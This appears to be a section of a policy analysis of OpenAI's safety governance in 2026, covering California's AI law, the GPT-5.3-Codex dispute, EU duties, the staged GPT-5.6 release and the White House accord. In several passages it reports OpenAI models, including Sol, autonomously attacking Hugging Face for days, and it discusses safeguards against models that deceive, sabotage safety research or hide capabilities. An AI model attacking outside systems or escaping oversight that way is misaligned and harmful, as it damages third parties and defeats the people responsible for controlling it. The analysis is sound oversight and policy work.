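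OpenAI lobbied against the law in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to make the law stricter by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this would raise costs for smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, but that the protections might still be needed. OpenAI had warned California a year earlier that young companies often cannot absorb such costs. But the change would extend the law to the stage where the July attack happened, which rules about releases do not cover.

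### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and that precautionary rating triggered the framework's requirement for misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. These safeguards are supposed to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

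According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke California's law and its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards. OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said that the model had not shown this ability and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

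The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the text was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to act against its developer. But OpenAI settled what its own rule meant in the document that accompanied the launch, when the looser reading was convenient. It was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It assumed the model was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on substitute tests and staff judgment to conclude that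 the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, the rule would have required the extra safeguards.

The company's defence is also a rare public statement of what the SAG concluded about a particular model. OpenAI's spokesperson said the judgment of the SAG and other internal experts confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The SAG's view meant fewer safeguards for the model.

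#### After the Hugging Face attack

The dispute revived in July 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. This is a fair question about GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype that took part, but the attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, a different model from five months earlier, had the same autonomy.

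Several experts went further and argued that the models in the attack had already reached Critical, so OpenAI should have halted their development. Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition supported this, but acknowledged that it refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating, but promised a technical report after completing its review. Two weeks later, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

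The state does not appear to have made a public finding on the original complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and in February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Penalties could run into millions of dollars, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size, and the model stayed on sale throughout the dispute. A finding against OpenAI would matter more for later launches, because its lawyers would have a reason to insist that safety staff resolve unclear rules before a release.

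### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a document for regulators. OpenAI describes it as the company's official framework under California's law and as the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the European Union's Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework remains in force as the company's own policy, which may go beyond what the law requires.

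The legal document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, so the law brought back much of the subject that OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework 13 months earlier. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release is often the best protection, so a bad test result on manipulation would be unlikely to delay a launch.

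For most of these risks, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability. The top tier for cyberattacks closely follows the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, but the legal document does not require OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches that tier. Such a model is subject only to the document's general rule against releasing a model with too much remaining risk.

#### Which promises are now law

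In the document it wrote to satisfy two laws, OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved" for use and release, but does not name who approves it. For that, the document relies on an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy that the chief executive can amend.

The reference could make the appendix part of the framework that California requires OpenAI to follow, so skipping the SAG's review without justification might be unlawful. But if it is only a pointer for curious readers, nothing in the Preparedness Framework binds OpenAI in law. Even the first reading would constrain OpenAI less than it seems to, because the appendix lets the chief executive decide without the SAG.

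The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on a specific promise in the Preparedness Framework about misalignment safeguards. The legal document has no matching promise for a model in the second tier for cyberattacks, so the same complaint would probably be harder to make today. OpenAI's strictest rule, which halts development of Critical models, also seems to fall outside the legal document. OpenAI may have wanted to keep courts from enforcing its ambitious promises so that it could go on making them. That is understandable, but it means the state may not be able to enforce OpenAI's strictest rules.

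#### Europe and the Irish company

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the code. The subsidiary's board oversees the risks for EU purposes.

The European duties are more continuous than California's. OpenAI must produce a report on each covered model and revise it if new facts undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, for example after a serious incident. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether the report needs an update. If it finds it has not followed the code, it must write and carry out a plan to correct the failure.

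The governance framework does not specify whether the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, whose parent company builds the models, could refuse to launch a model in Europe. The European Commission has more power. Under the AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a power to stop a model, but it applies only to the European market, and the Commission would normally use it on a model already on sale.

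### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

The longest publicly documented delay outsiders have caused to an OpenAI launch was not based on any of these laws. In June 2026, OpenAI was ready to release the GPT-5.6 family. It had judged that Sol, the strongest model in the family, was below the Critical level in cybersecurity because, in tests against Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

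The government then asked OpenAI to release the model in stages. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science and technology office, and that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Altman told staff on 24 June that OpenAI would start with a small group of partners. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported.

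OpenAI's public description was milder than Altman's memo. Its announcement said it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it supplied names and officials gave feedback. Altman's memo is probably closer to how the arrangement felt inside the company, since a chief executive has little reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own staff.

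OpenAI began previewing its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June with about 20 vetted partners (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models to everyone on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Fortune, 2026).

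#### The legal basis

No law required OpenAI to wait. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days. The deadline for the design was 1 August, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, so the arrangement did not yet exist. The order also disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to another law firm, Alston & Bird.

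After reporters wrote that the White House had given OpenAI a green light, an official said, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that decisions on timing and scope rested entirely with the companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all the relevant agencies had "tested and approved" the model.

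OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in law, but refusing would have been risky. OpenAI knew the government could restrict a company it did not trust. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had used export controls, which are binding, to force Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its best models. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the United States now had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Critics pointed out that a company refused clearance would have no published criteria to meet and no right of appeal. These objections seem right as a matter of fairness. The government's request still acted as a check on OpenAI, because it delayed Sol's general release after the company's own process had found it ready. No other outside body is known to have done this. Roytburg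 and Nolan report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch, so the delay may have set the company back less than it appears.

Officials examined the product that customers would use, not how the model behaved in OpenAI's own tests. On 7 July, the day OpenAI learned that it could go ahead, it resumed the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, in which Sol took part. No public account shows whether OpenAI told officials about the server crash that had interrupted those evaluations.

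The voluntary arrangement was apparently ready by early August. In a consultant's blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) reports that the White House reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. Companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release and receive protection for their intellectual property in return. OpenAI had said it did not want customer-by-customer access to become the long-term default, and a fixed window with known terms would be easier to plan for. But if companies can decline to take part, the government's real influence will still come from what it might do to those that refuse.

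### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the White House published an accord on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, represents it in the later talks. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

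The September text set no dates. In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

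OpenAI has safety staff and a board committee that is independent of management, so it already does some of what this would require. The external auditor would be the main change, since OpenAI dropped its own general promise of outside audits in 2025. But the auditors would have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and release several models before receiving a report.

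The accord gives no auditor the power to stop a launch, and no official the power to punish a company that misses a date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Until it does, the accord's effect at OpenAI depends largely on who receives the auditor's findings. If they go to management, they would serve as advice to the chief executive. If they go straight to the SSC, the committee would have evidence about a model from outside OpenAI's own staff, and it already has the power to act on that evidence before a release.
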